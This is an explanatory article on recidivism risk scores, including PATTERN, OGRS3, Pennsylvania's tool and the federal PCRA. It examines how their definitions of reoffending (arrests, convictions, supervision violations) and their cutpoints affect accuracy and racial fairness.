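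PATTERN has four point tables, which cover general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. According to an April 2022 overview by the National Institute of Justice, version 1.2 came into use in January 2020, and a year later the Institute's consultants reported errors in some of its underlying measures. Version 1.3, which uses 15 facts about each prisoner, replaced it in 2022 and is the latest version.

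### Two scales and one credit

Prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes or other approved activities, or 15 days if their risk is minimum or low and has not risen over two consecutive assessments. The difference is about 60 days a year. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that in practice a prisoner can earn the credits without joining any programme, as long as he doesn't refuse one that staff recommend or otherwise lose eligibility. Prisoners rated medium or high risk still earn the 10 days, but they have to petition the warden before the credits count towards leaving prison.

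A prisoner needs a minimum or low rating on both scales to earn the extra five days. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied version 1.3 to 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The table gives their ratings at the last assessment before release, where "lower" means minimum or low risk and "higher" means medium or high.

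| Rating | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lower on both scales | 16,673 (47.5%) | 4,143 (80.3%) |
| Higher on the general scale only | 2,445 (7.0%) | 625 (12.1%) |
| Higher on the violent scale only | 1,597 (4.5%) | 47 (0.9%) |
| Higher on both scales | 14,421 (41.0%) | 342 (6.6%) |

Of the 1,014 women with a higher rating on at least one scale, 62% had it only on the general scale, compared with 13% of such men. These figures include people whose offences disqualified them from earning credits, who made up 43% of the men and 12% of the women. Many disqualifying offences are violent, so the general scale alone probably accounts for more than 13% of higher ratings among eligible men.

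Under the point tables, the same person can get different ratings on the two scales. For example, a 35-year-old man is in prison for fraud. He has a long criminal record (11 points under the federal sentencing rules) but no history of violence, escape or prison misconduct. He has a high school diploma and doesn't need drug treatment. On the general scale he gets 21 points for his age and 32 for his record, minus 2 for the diploma and 6 for having no drug treatment need. His total of 45 is in the medium range (40 to 54). On the violent scale the same facts give 12 + 12 − 2 − 3 = 19, which is low, but he still loses the extra credits because of his general rating.

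Completing two programmes would take 6 points off his general score and bring it to 39, the highest score that still counts as low. Turning 41 would take off 7 points. Programmes can be hard to get into. GAO reviewed the files of 16 prisoners and found that 10 had waited more than two years for at least one programme.

A prisoner can also lose his credits because of his score on the violent scale. A 24-year-old man with the same diploma and lack of drug need, almost no criminal record, but a minor act of violence in the past five years scores 32 on the general scale (low) and 25 on the violent scale (medium).

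### What counts as a new offence

The general scale predicts "any return to FBOP custody or rearrest" within three years of release (FBOP is the Federal Bureau of Prisons). Arrests for traffic offences don't count, except for drunk or drugged driving. The violent scale predicts a rearrest for an act of violence within the same three years. Six categories in the Bureau's offence classification qualify: homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, weapons, and other violent offences.

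The weapons category makes this definition broader than some others. A former prisoner whom police find with a gun in his car would probably count as a violent recidivist, even if he had threatened nobody. The FBI list that ProPublica used for COMPAS has no such category, and the national definition behind the Public Safety Assessment requires actual or attempted physical injury. PATTERN also gives points for a current violent offence, a category that includes firearms violations.

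General recidivism includes a return to custody for breaking supervision rules. Most federal prisoners serve a period of supervised release after prison, and a court can send them back for breaching its conditions. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) reports that a supervision violation was the only reason 17,635 (7.9%) of the 222,970 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2015 counted as recidivists. If their overall recidivism rate was close to the 45% of the 2019 group, such violations alone accounted for about one recidivist in six.

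The Department's category of supervision violations includes new crimes as well as breaches of other conditions, so those 17,635 people are not all technical violators. Only 54% of them went back to federal prison. The others presumably count because police arrested them for the violation, so a definition that dropped returns to prison but kept every arrest would still include many violations.

Critics told the Department that counting violations would penalise Black and Hispanic prisoners. The Department replied that leaving violations out would increase racial disparity. The violation-only rate was 7.9% for white, 7.3% for Black and 7.5% for Hispanic people, so removing these cases would lower the white recidivism rate more than the Black one, but only by about 0.6 of a percentage point. The comparison doesn't show whether officers treat the same missed appointment the same way for everyone.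 Removing violations would matter most for the remaining group, which combines Asian and Native American people and had a violation-only rate of 13.8%.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, criticised PATTERN's definition of recidivism in a statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022). It argued that arrests measure policing more reliably than crime, and that supervision officers watch former prisoners so closely that minor breaches often send them back to prison. The ACLU wanted PATTERN to count only new convictions. According to its statement, the Department of Justice said in 2020 that it kept arrests because it lacked conviction data and because other federal agencies used a similar definition, which made their rates easier to compare.

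The second reason has little to do with whether a prisoner should get credits. The first is more serious, but it doesn't apply to the ACLU's smaller proposal to drop returns to custody for technical violations and minor offences, because the Department should already know why it took someone back into its own prisons. The 2024 revalidation still used the original definition of recidivism.

Violations also affect the violent outcome because they can reduce the time a person spends in the community. If a court sends someone back to prison for two years, he counts as a general recidivist, but police have little chance to arrest him for violence during that time. Neither definition adjusts for the time spent in prison.

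### A steady AUC over very different outcomes

The revalidation covers follow-up windows of one, two and three years. In the table, AUC is for the last assessment before release. The final column is the positive predictive value (PPV) of a higher (medium or high) rating, calculated from the report's counts.

| Outcome and window | Base rate | AUC | PPV of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general, one year | 28.5% | 0.750 | 44% |
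| Men, general, two years | 39.8% | 0.767 | 60% |
| Men, general, three years | 46.8% | 0.775 | 68% |
| Men, violent, one year | 7.8% | 0.767 | 14% |
| Men, violent, two years | 14.0% | 0.766 | 24% |
| Men, violent, three years | 18.9% | 0.770 | 32% |
| Women, general, one year | 17.4% | 0.771 | 39% |
| Women, general, two years | 25.5% | 0.772 | 52% |
| Women, general, three years | 31.4% | 0.776 | 61% |
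| Women, violent, one year | 2.0% | 0.760 | 7% |
| Women, violent, two years | 3.9% | 0.751 | 14% |
| Women, violent, three years | 5.5% | 0.745 | 18% |

All twelve AUCs are between 0.745 and 0.776, and the National Institute of Justice calls them all strong. The base rates range from 2.0% to 46.8%. The AUC is 0.767 for both men's general recidivism over two years and men's violent recidivism over one year, but a higher rating was correct for about 60% of the men who received one in the first case and 14% in the second.

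The violent rate also grows faster than the general rate. Between the first and third years, men's general rate rose by about two thirds, while their violent rate more than doubled. The general rate counts each person only once, often for a minor event soon after release. Someone arrested for shoplifting in the first year already counts as a general recidivist, but can still become a violent one in the third.

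Extending the window also changes the error rates, although nobody's score changes. Among men with no general recidivism in the first year, 37% had a higher rating, compared with 29% among men with none in three years. Many of the men who count as false positives after one year were rearrested or returned to custody in the second or third.

The AUC also doesn't show where the cutpoints are. PATTERN's tools for men and women have similar AUCs for violence, 0.770 and 0.745, but their ratings differ widely. PATTERN gave 46% of men a higher rating for violence, about two and a half times the share who had a violent arrest, and missed 22% of the men who had one. It gave only 7.5% of women a higher rating and missed 76% of those who had a violent arrest.

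The labels mean different things on the two scales. Over three years, 31.4% of men with a low general rating had a new arrest or return to custody, while 21.1% of men with a medium violent rating had a violent arrest. A man with a medium violent rating loses the extra credits, while a man with a low general rating may keep them. This can make sense because a violent arrest is worse than most other outcomes, but it depends on a judgement about how much each kind of crime matters, which a prisoner or warden can't learn from the word "medium".

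The headline AUCs also come from the most favourable moment. At the first assessment, after people arrive in prison, the twelve AUCs were between 0.709 and 0.748. Prisoners earn credits throughout their sentences, so the earlier and less accurate ratings affect their release dates too. (Hester and Labrecque worked out all the ratings retrospectively, since these people left before PATTERN came into use.)

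In January 2020 the Department of Justice called PATTERN a neutral tool because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. For general recidivism among men, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. But AUCs don't test calibration. When the consultants later checked calibration by race in the original 2019 data, they found much the same differences as in version 1.3.

### Opposite racial errors on the two scales

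The consultants' main test of racial neutrality uses a regression to estimate the average difference in the chance of the outcome between each group and white people with the same PATTERN score. A negative figure in the table means that the group reoffended less often than white people with the same score, so the scale overpredicted its risk. The figures are in percentage points over three years, and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

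| Compared with white people | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

The general scale overpredicts for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredicts for Native Americans. The violent scale underpredicts for Black men by almost five points, and slightly for Black women and Hispanic men. The other differences on the violent scale could be due to chance. The results for Asian women are weak on both scales because there were only 96, and only one had a violent arrest.

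For Black men, the error on the general scale has grown over successive release groups. For Black women, it rose from 6.9 points in the 2018 group to 7.9 in the 2019 group. For Hispanic men, it shrank from about six points to four. The report suggests that changes in arrest rates may be part of the reason, but the tool already overpredicted for Black women in the data its developers started with.

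The report describes the one-year and two-year test results as similar but does not include them. Its counts allow a rough check for men. The next table shows the PPV of a higher rating for each group.

| Outcome and window | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, one year | 49% | 41% | 44% | 63% |
| General, two years | 64% | 57% | 58% | 77% |
| General, three years | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
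| Violent, one year | 12% | 16% | 11% | 15% |
| Violent, two years | 20% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Violent, three years | 27% | 36% | 28% | 34% |

The gap between Black and white men has the same direction in every window, but its size changes. On the general scale, it shrinks from eight points after one year to six after three. On the violent scale, it grows from four points to nine, mainly because violent arrests become more common. Among men with a higher violent rating, Black men were about a third more likely than white men to have a violent arrest, whichever window is used. This comparison is rough because the medium and high categories are broad, and Black and white men within them may have different average scores.

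The false positive rate on the general scale, meaning the share of men who stayed out of trouble for three years but had a higher rating, was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. On the violent scale, the rates among men without a violent arrest were 47% and 29%, even though that scale underpredicts Black men's risk. This can happen because the base rates differ: 24.8% of Black men and 13.0% of white men had a violent arrest. Lowering Black men's violent scores would narrow the gap in false positive rates but worsen the underprediction. Lowering their general scores would reduce both the gap and that scale's overprediction of their risk.

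Overprediction is clearest among women. White women had a higher rate of general recidivism than Black women (34.2% against 26.6%), but the general scale gave a higher rating to a slightly larger share of Black women (21% against 20%).

The general rating, by contrast, underestimates risk for Native American men. Among those with a lower general rating, 53% had a new arrest or return to custody within three years, compared with 27% of all men with that rating. Supervision violations may partly explain the gap, because the Department's combined group of Asian and Native American people has a high violation-only rate.

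All these tests measure errors against recorded arrests and returns to custody. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, as the ACLU argues, the general scale overpredicts Black people's actual offending by more than the tests show. The violent scale may then underpredict their violent offending by less than the tests show, or not at all. The National Institute of Justice accepts that its data may be biased and says it is often impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is real.

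### New cutpoints in 2022

The Attorney General changed the cutpoints when the Department of Justice adopted version 1.3. The department's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives the aims as reducing racial disparities and letting more people earn credits, while maintaining public safety. The change applied only to the general scale. It raised the cutpoint between low and medium risk for both men and women, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023). More people in every group fell below the new cutpoint, and the increases were proportionally larger for minority groups. Disparities narrowed in every comparison except the one between white and Hispanic women, where the disparity stayed the same.

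Changing the cutpoints doesn't change anyone's score, so the AUC stays the same and people with the same score still reoffend at different rates depending on their race. The Department acknowledged that the new cutpoints would not directly correct the racial errors in prediction. The new cutpoints do reduce the harm from those errors, because fewer people lose credits when their general score overstates their risk.

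Raising the cutoff on the general scale can't move people into the lower category if the violent scale also gives them a higher rating. In the 2019 group, raising the general cutoff until nobody was above it would have moved 2,445 men into the lower category. The 14,421 men with higher ratings on both scales would have stayed in the higher category. The general cutoff matters more for women, because 625 of the 1,014 women with a higher rating had one on the general scale alone.

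The Department had earlier tried a different remedy, removing two factors from the score that it thought might carry racial bias: age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person surrendered voluntarily. This lowered the tool's accuracy by about 1%, and the overprediction remained.

### The search for a reconviction outcome

At meetings with the Department in September 2022, outside experts and advocates again asked for a narrower definition of recidivism, such as one based on convictions. A year later, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) announced that professors and students at the University of California, Berkeley would help the agency develop one. The agency hoped that this work, the Recidivism Coding Project, would lead to new federal measures "in the near future."

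The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Department of Justice, already publishes reconviction rates for people leaving state prisons, though it lacks conviction data for some states. The announcement overlooks this when it says the project would make the Bureau of Prisons the first part of the Department to look beyond rearrest. Police in any state can arrest a former federal prisoner, so the Berkeley team needs case outcomes from courts across the country.

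The National Institute of Justice wrote in August 2024 that using reconviction as the outcome might reduce some of the racial differences, but that it did not know when the data would be ready. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data. More than two years after the announcement, PATTERN still had no reconviction data for training or testing.

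GAO also found that the August 2024 revalidation was still the most recent. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), published in a criminology journal, tests the tool's accuracy, change over time and racial neutrality. Two of the three researchers are consultants to the Institute, so the article is not an independent check.

The next revalidation was supposed to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. Their three-year follow-up ended in September 2023. This would be the first group to include people whom prison staff had scored with PATTERN before release, and some would have earned extra credits because of their scores. The results would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic changed who left prison early, and both the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed whom police arrested.

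The credits are still in use. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced in September that a new office reporting to its director would oversee how staff calculate them.

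## Scores that predict a new conviction: England and Wales, and a US state

PATTERN's developers are still waiting for court data, but prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used scores that predict a new conviction or police caution for decades. The main one is the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS). Staff calculated the first version by hand in the 1990s. The third version, OGRS3, gives the percentage chance of reoffending within one year and within two years. According to *UK*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the inputs are gender, age at the current conviction and at the first sanction, the number of previous sanctions, and the type of offence.

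OGRS3 is part of a larger questionnaire, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), whose results are used in decisions about bail, sentencing and the type of prison. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025.

### What "proven" covers

The Ministry of Justice calls the outcome "proven reoffending." An offence counts if a person commits it during the follow-up window and is later convicted or cautioned for it. A caution is a formal police warning, given without going to court, to someone who admits an offence. The outcome is therefore slightly wider than reconviction, but it leaves out offences that police deal with informally.

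The Ministry's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) lists the other limits on what the official reoffending rates count. The rates exclude offences outside England and Wales, offences that police seldom enter on the national computer, such as speeding and television licence evasion, and offences that other bodies prosecute, such as benefit fraud. They also exclude breaches of court orders, because the statisticians want to count only new offences. PATTERN's general outcome, by contrast, counts a return to custody for breaking supervision rules.

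The official reoffending rates use a one-year follow-up window, then a six-month waiting period for courts to finish their cases. Suppose a man leaves prison on 1 January 2024 and steals a car that November. He counts as a reoffender if a court convicts him of the theft by the end of June 2025, but not if it convicts him in August.

The main test of the scores used yet another waiting period. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision in the second half of 2018. They followed each person for two years and counted convictions and cautions on the police computer by 2 November 2022, roughly two years after the follow-up ended. The developers of another score seem to have waited about one year, and for some scores the original waiting rule is unclear. A score fitted with a short wait will tend to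 look too low when evaluators allow a longer one, because the longer wait includes late convictions that the developers missed.

### Separate scores for separate crimes

Alongside OGRS3, the prison and probation service (HMPPS) has used one score for violence in general and another for the most serious crimes. Of the people Craik and colleagues followed, 45.1% had a proven reoffence of any kind within two years, 27.6% had a violent one, and 2.1% had a serious one. Serious reoffences include sexual offences and crimes such as murder and grievous bodily harm.

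The violent rate is high partly because the category is broad. The list of less serious violence in the March 2026 edition of HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020) includes public order offences, criminal damage and harassment, as well as assaults. A man who damages a neighbour's fence could therefore count as a violent reoffender.

HMPPS sorts both scores into bands with the same names but different cutpoints. A two-year chance of 6.9% or more is "very high" for serious crime, while a score of up to 29% is "low" for violence in general. HMPPS warns staff that the percentages for serious crime may seem small because these crimes are rare. The average for serious crime on its community caseload was about 1.6% in June 2023, and most people were below that.

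The March 2026 edition accompanied a new set of scores. ARP appears to replace OGRS3, and the Violent Reoffending Predictor covers violence in general. Each non-sexual score now has a brief version, which uses fixed facts such as age and criminal record, and an extended version, which adds changeable ones such as housing, work and drug use. The two versions address complaints by Craik and colleagues that OGRS3 ignored everything that can change and that the old violence score needed a full OASys assessment, which 45% of their sample did not have. The results below are for the older scores.

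### How well OGRS3 predicted

Craik and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked people with a concordance index, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. OGRS3 reached 0.736 for the whole sample and 0.711 for people with a full OASys assessment. A newer version, OGRS4, scored almost the same (0.737 and 0.711), but HMPPS never used it for individuals for lack of resources.

OGRS3 also overestimated the reoffending rate by 3.8 percentage points, predicting about 48.9% when the actual rate was 45.1%. In the high-risk band, the error was more than six points. The Ministry still calls the score "well calibrated" overall, because it applies that label whenever the odds of the actual and predicted rates differ by less than about a quarter. A prediction of 50.6% for this sample would also have met that standard.

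Some of the overestimate may come from the pandemic. The researchers chose data from 2018 to 2020 to avoid its effects, but lockdowns began in March 2020, and the two-year follow-up of someone sentenced in December 2018 ran until December 2020.

The error is much larger for people partway through their sentences, because OGRS3 does not adjust for the months a person has already spent in the community without reoffending. When Craik and colleagues applied it to everyone under supervision on 30 June 2018, it overestimated reoffending by 13 to 17 points in the medium, high and very high bands. Some of these people had already got through the riskiest early months, but OGRS3 scored them as if they had just been released.

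The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) gives two-year rates by ethnic group.

| Group | People | Any proven reoffence | Violent | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59,834 | 47.7% | 29.9% | 2.14% |
| Black | 5,591 | 47.6% | 26.1% | 3.11% |
| Mixed | 2,677 | 52.3% | 32.4% | 3.77% |
| Asian | 4,251 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 1.76% |
| Not known | 7,938 | 26.5% | 14.9% | 1.05% |

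Black and white people had the same overall rate of reoffending. Black people had a lower rate of violent reoffending, but their rate of serious reoffending was about 45% higher. An auditor who compared the two groups could therefore report no gap, or a gap in either direction, depending on which type of reoffending they measured. People of unknown ethnicity reoffended far less than anyone else, so the rates for the named groups could change noticeably if the Ministry could assign them to those groups.

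The figures also don't adjust for how long each person was free to reoffend. Courts and probation staff sent some people to prison during the two years, before they had any proven reoffence of the type in question. For serious crime, this happened to 26% of people of mixed ethnicity, 22% of white people, 21% of Black people and 15% of Asian people. The true gap between Asian people and the others is therefore probably a little wider than the table shows.

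OGRS3 ranked Black people and people of mixed ethnicity less accurately than white and Asian people. Among people with a full OASys assessment, however, its average predictions for each ethnic group passed the Ministry's calibration test. An earlier official study, quoted by Statewatch, found that two other OASys scores predicted violent reoffending less accurately for Black and mixed-ethnicity people, and non-violent reoffending less accurately for all the minority groups, even after allowing for differences in risk.

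### Pennsylvania's move from arrests to convictions

The English scores never used arrests, so they can't show the effect of switching between arrest and conviction as the outcome. Pennsylvania made that switch. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk score that judges could use as an aid in sentencing. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing spent most of the next decade on it, and its research list includes studies of the effect of leaving age, gender or county out of the score.

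In March 2017 the Commission adopted a proposal for public comment, which it then published in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette. The proposal's recidivism rates were based on arrests, but the Commission wrote in the notice that it was re-analysing the data to remove some arrests. According to *Pennsylvania Sentencing Algorithm Explained*, a law firm's blog post, the Defender Association of Philadelphia, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, persuaded the Commission that year to use convictions instead. The reason, according to the post, was that police arrest people of colour at a much higher rate than white people, so a score fitted to arrests would rate people of colour as much more likely to reoffend.

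The Pennsylvania Code now defines reoffending as a new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years that results in a conviction. The three years start at release from confinement, or at sentencing for people who stay in the community. Technical violations don't count, and neither do charges in federal court or in other states. A Philadelphia man who commits a robbery in Camden, New Jersey, has not reoffended under this definition. The score's inputs include the number and type of prior convictions, so a dismissed charge should not raise a person's score through his criminal record.

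Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University using the Commission's data found that 18.8% of people had a new conviction within three years. More than half of the sample had a prior record score of zero, the lowest level in the state's sentencing guidelines. Of these people, 15% had a new conviction, so the rate for everyone else must have been about 23% or more.

These rates may be too low for the Commission's purpose because the Carnegie Mellon team's 2022 report starts the three-year follow-up at the previous conviction. Read literally, this means that a woman who spends thirty months of that period in prison has only six months in which to reoffend.

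Counting convictions instead of arrests can only lower the base rate, since everyone convicted has also been arrested. The effect on the gap between racial groups is harder to predict. The gap narrows only if arrests lead to conviction less often in the group with more arrests than in the other group, and this is an assumption in the blog post.

### The case for counting only convictions

In *Arrests as Guilt* (2018), the law professor Roberts argues that American courts, officials and researchers routinely treat an arrest as if it proved guilt, including when they measure recidivism and build risk scores. An arrest requires only "probable cause," which judges in a 1981 survey that Roberts cites put at a probability of about 46% on average. An arrest can therefore be lawful even if the officer thinks the person is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

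Even when an officer has seen what happened, the act alone may not be a crime. A man walking through a private building is trespassing only if he lacks permission, and the officer may not find out whether he has it until later. A woman who hits someone may have been defending herself. The law leaves such questions for prosecutors and courts to consider after the arrest.

Officers also have reasons for making arrests that have little to do with guilt. Roberts lists overtime pay for court appearances, pressure to produce arrest numbers, the chance to search someone, and the wish to take control of a tense situation. Roberts also quotes an estimate that about a third of American arrests end in dismissal or acquittal. A score that counts every arrest as reoffending therefore partly predicts what police will do.

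Failed charges can affect a score through its inputs as well as its outcome. Pennsylvania's rule excludes them from both, as Kentucky's conviction models did. A score that excluded them only from the outcome would still penalise people for cases they had won.

This argument is strongest where a score can lengthen someone's punishment, because a court could not punish them for the failed charge. It is weaker where probation staff use the score to decide whom to help, because a dropped charge is sometimes a sign that a person is in trouble, and staff who ignore it may offer help too late.

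HMPPS bases its scores only on convictions and other formal sanctions, but it tells staff to consider alleged offences that led to no sanction when they make their own assessment of the risk of serious harm. These include cases in which police questioned someone without charging him or a court acquitted him. Staff must check how reliable the information is, but a charge that did not lead to a conviction can still affect the final risk level, and so how closely they supervise him.

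### What convictions leave out

The most obvious objection is that most crimes never lead to a conviction. A 2003 survey, cited in the *Guide to proven reoffending statistics*, suggested that about 3.8 million people in England and Wales had committed an offence in the previous year. The official reoffending figures for 2005–06 were based on about 629,000 people, roughly a sixth of that estimate. The Ministry's statisticians describe the people they can count as a small and probably unrepresentative part of all active offenders.

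A conviction also can't correct for police attention, because police have to find a suspect before a court can convict him. Counting convictions removes some of the people whom police wrongly arrested but adds none of those whom they missed. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, describe a workshop in which British police officers, community representatives and academics discussed uses of AI in policing. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea of predicting a person's offending, so a better outcome definition would probably not have changed their minds. (The organisers recruited mainly people already working on racial bias, who are not typical of police officers.)

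Domestic abuse cases show how counting only proven reoffending can distort a test of accuracy. HMPPS tells staff that its scores predict proven reoffending just as well for people with domestic abuse concerns as for others, and that staff who override the score usually make the prediction worse. But suppose a man has a low score, and an officer raises his risk level because police have been to his home six times and his partner has always refused to testify. If he attacks her again and she again refuses to testify, he has no proven reoffence. A researcher would then record the officer's judgement as wrong and the low score as correct.

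Plea bargains can move an offence from the serious category to the broader violent one, for example when prosecutors accept a plea to actual bodily harm from a man they could have charged with grievous bodily harm. HMPPS advises staff to look at the general violence score in such cases, since it covers both offences. This helps staff assess the individual, but the serious score's developers will still have counted people like him as not having seriously reoffended.

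Slow courts also remove cases, but less visibly. In the *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period*, Ministry of Justice analysts followed people who entered the official figures in 2016–17. Of these, 29.4% had a proven reoffence within one year, 38.6% within two and 53.2% within seven. The analysts kept the six-month waiting period the same for every window, so a longer window also picks up earlier offences that courts took a long time to deal with. The car thief convicted in August would be missing from the one-year figure but would appear in the two-year one. Some of the nine-point rise between those two figures is therefore due to court delay, not new crime.

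If courts slow down, fewer convictions fall within the follow-up window, so the measured reoffending rate falls even if behaviour doesn't change. The analysts warn that the pandemic and a barristers' strike in 2022 affected their figures for the longer windows. The missed convictions are unlikely to be spread evenly, because serious charges and contested trials usually take longer than guilty pleas to minor charges. If people in one ethnic group plead not guilty more often, more of their convictions will come too late to count, and their recorded reoffending rate will be too low.

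From 2015 to December 2020, the government paid private probation companies partly according to their clients' proven reoffending. Officials used OGRS4, the version that HMPPS never used for individuals, to adjust each company's reoffending rate for its clients' initial risk. The adjustment could account for differences in age, gender and criminal record, but not for a backlog in the local courts.

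Police and prosecutors also decide which offences they pursue. One police force may caution a teenager for shoplifting while another asks him to apologise to the shop, and only the caution counts as a proven reoffence. In an American county whose prosecutors send most drug cases to treatment, a score fitted to convictions will make drug users look safer than it would in a county that prosecutes more of those cases.

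### The same arrests, different convictions

A hypothetical example shows how much this discretion can matter for fairness. Two groups of 1,000 people each leave prison, and within two years police arrest 400 people in each group once. In group A, 50% of the arrests end in conviction, and in group B, 70% do. The base rate for rearrest is 40% in both groups, but for reconviction it is 20% in group A and 28% in group B.

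Now suppose a tool flagged 400 people in each group as higher risk, and 240 of the 400 in each group had a new arrest. Suppose also that an arrest of a flagged person is as likely to end in conviction as any other arrest in the same group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged and reconvicted | 120 | 168 |
| Positive predictive value, rearrest | 60% | 60% |
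| Positive predictive value, reconviction | 30% | 42% |
| False positive rate, rearrest | 27% | 27% |
| False positive rate, reconviction | 35% | 32% |

The tool treats the groups identically if the outcome is rearrest, but if the outcome is reconviction, the same flags are wrong more often for group A. An auditor using reconviction would conclude that the tool overestimates group A's risk, and a developer who corrected the error would lower that group's scores relative to group B's.

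The change can also hide a gap in arrest rates. If police had arrested 56% of group A instead of 40%, the reconviction rate would be 28% in both groups. An auditor looking only at convictions would see the same risk in both groups, although police had arrested one far more often.

Whether the correction is right depends on why group A's cases failed more often. Police may have arrested people in group A on weaker evidence, so that more of them were innocent and reconviction is the better measure. Or the groups may have offended equally, but more people in group B pleaded guilty because they were in jail awaiting trial and wanted to go home. Group B's higher reconviction rate would then come from being held before trial rather than from offending more, and lowering group A's scores would be a mistake. The counts of arrests and convictions are the same in both cases, so researchers would need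 to read the case files and record why each charge failed or led to a plea.

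## Whether arrests for violence are a fairer measure: the federal probation score

Researchers rarely have case files detailed enough to show why charges failed, so many who distrust arrest data still use arrest as the outcome but count only arrests for violent crime. They argue that police decide whom to stop and search for drugs, but a robbery or beating usually has a victim who can call the police and describe the attacker, so an arrest for violence should depend less on where officers choose to look.

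Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, relied on this argument when they tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers complete when someone starts supervision. Its 15 items are worth up to 18 points. Up to nine come from criminal history and age, and the rest from work and education, social networks, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change. Officers use the total to decide how closely to supervise someone and which services to offer. Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA and worked for the office that runs federal probation, so the study was not independent. The results below are for the first version of the PCRA, and the office has since developed a second.

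### One score, two outcomes

Skeem and Lowenkamp asked whether a given PCRA score means the same probability of arrest for Black and white people. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp asked the same question about COMPAS the same year. Both studies took their method from educational testing.

The sample is 34,794 people in the abstract but 33,074 in the main analyses. The researchers randomly paired each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, so that differences in these traits could not explain a gap in arrests. They followed everyone for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average. "Any arrest" excluded technical violations of supervision. "Violent arrest" covered homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery and assault. Police arrested 31% of the Black group and 24% of the white group for any offence, and 9% of the Black group and 6% of the white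 group for a violent one.

The test compares a series of models. The first predicts arrest from the score alone. The next adds race, and if that improves the predictions, Black and white people with the same score have different chances of arrest. The last lets the effect of each extra point on the chance of arrest differ by race. Because the sample is large, Skeem and Lowenkamp required a p-value below 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05.

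For any arrest, neither addition met that standard. White people's odds of arrest were 8% lower than those of Black people with the same score. (The p-values work out at about 0.003 and 0.001, so under the usual threshold the researchers would have reported a racial difference, though a small one.)

Adding race improved the predictions of violent arrest. At the same score, white people's odds of a violent arrest were 17% lower, so the PCRA slightly overstated their risk relative to Black people's. Each extra point raised the odds by about the same proportion in both groups. The 17% is uncertain, because its 99.9% confidence interval runs from 31% lower to 1% higher.

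The table shows the share of people with an arrest in each PCRA category.

| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The researchers also tested the PCRA against an outcome that added revocations of supervision. They trusted this outcome less, and it depends most on officials' choices, because probation officers have a great deal of discretion over revocations. Yet it showed the smallest racial gap, with the odds for white people only 3% lower at a given score.

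If arrests for violence accurately reflect violent offending, the PCRA slightly understates Black people's risk of violence relative to white people's. The score's near-equality on arrests for any crime is harder to interpret because, as with PATTERN's general scale, the score could still overstate Black people's offending if police arrest them more readily for minor crimes.

Matching also removed differences that exist in a real caseload. In the unmatched group of 48,475 people, white people had 19% lower odds of any arrest and 26% lower odds of a violent arrest at the same score, and both differences were significant. Skeem and Lowenkamp treat the matched result as the main one because it isolates race, but probation officers supervise the unmatched group.

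Black people in the matched sample also had a higher average score, 7.37 points compared with 6.23 for white people. The gap is 0.34 standard deviations (d = 0.34), and the two distributions overlap by 86.5%. Without matching, the gap is 0.56 standard deviations. Skeem and Lowenkamp, like Flores and colleagues, don't count such a gap as bias, but they accept that it could do unequal harm if officials attached penalties to high scores.

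Criminal history accounts for 66% of the gap in the matched sample, and the largest part of that comes from the number of prior arrests. The PCRA counts prior arrests of every kind, including those for drugs, so the score still includes the more doubtful arrests even when the outcome is limited to violent ones.

### The case for violent arrests

Much of the appeal of using violent arrests as a measure comes from their contrast with drug arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of people arrested for drug offences.

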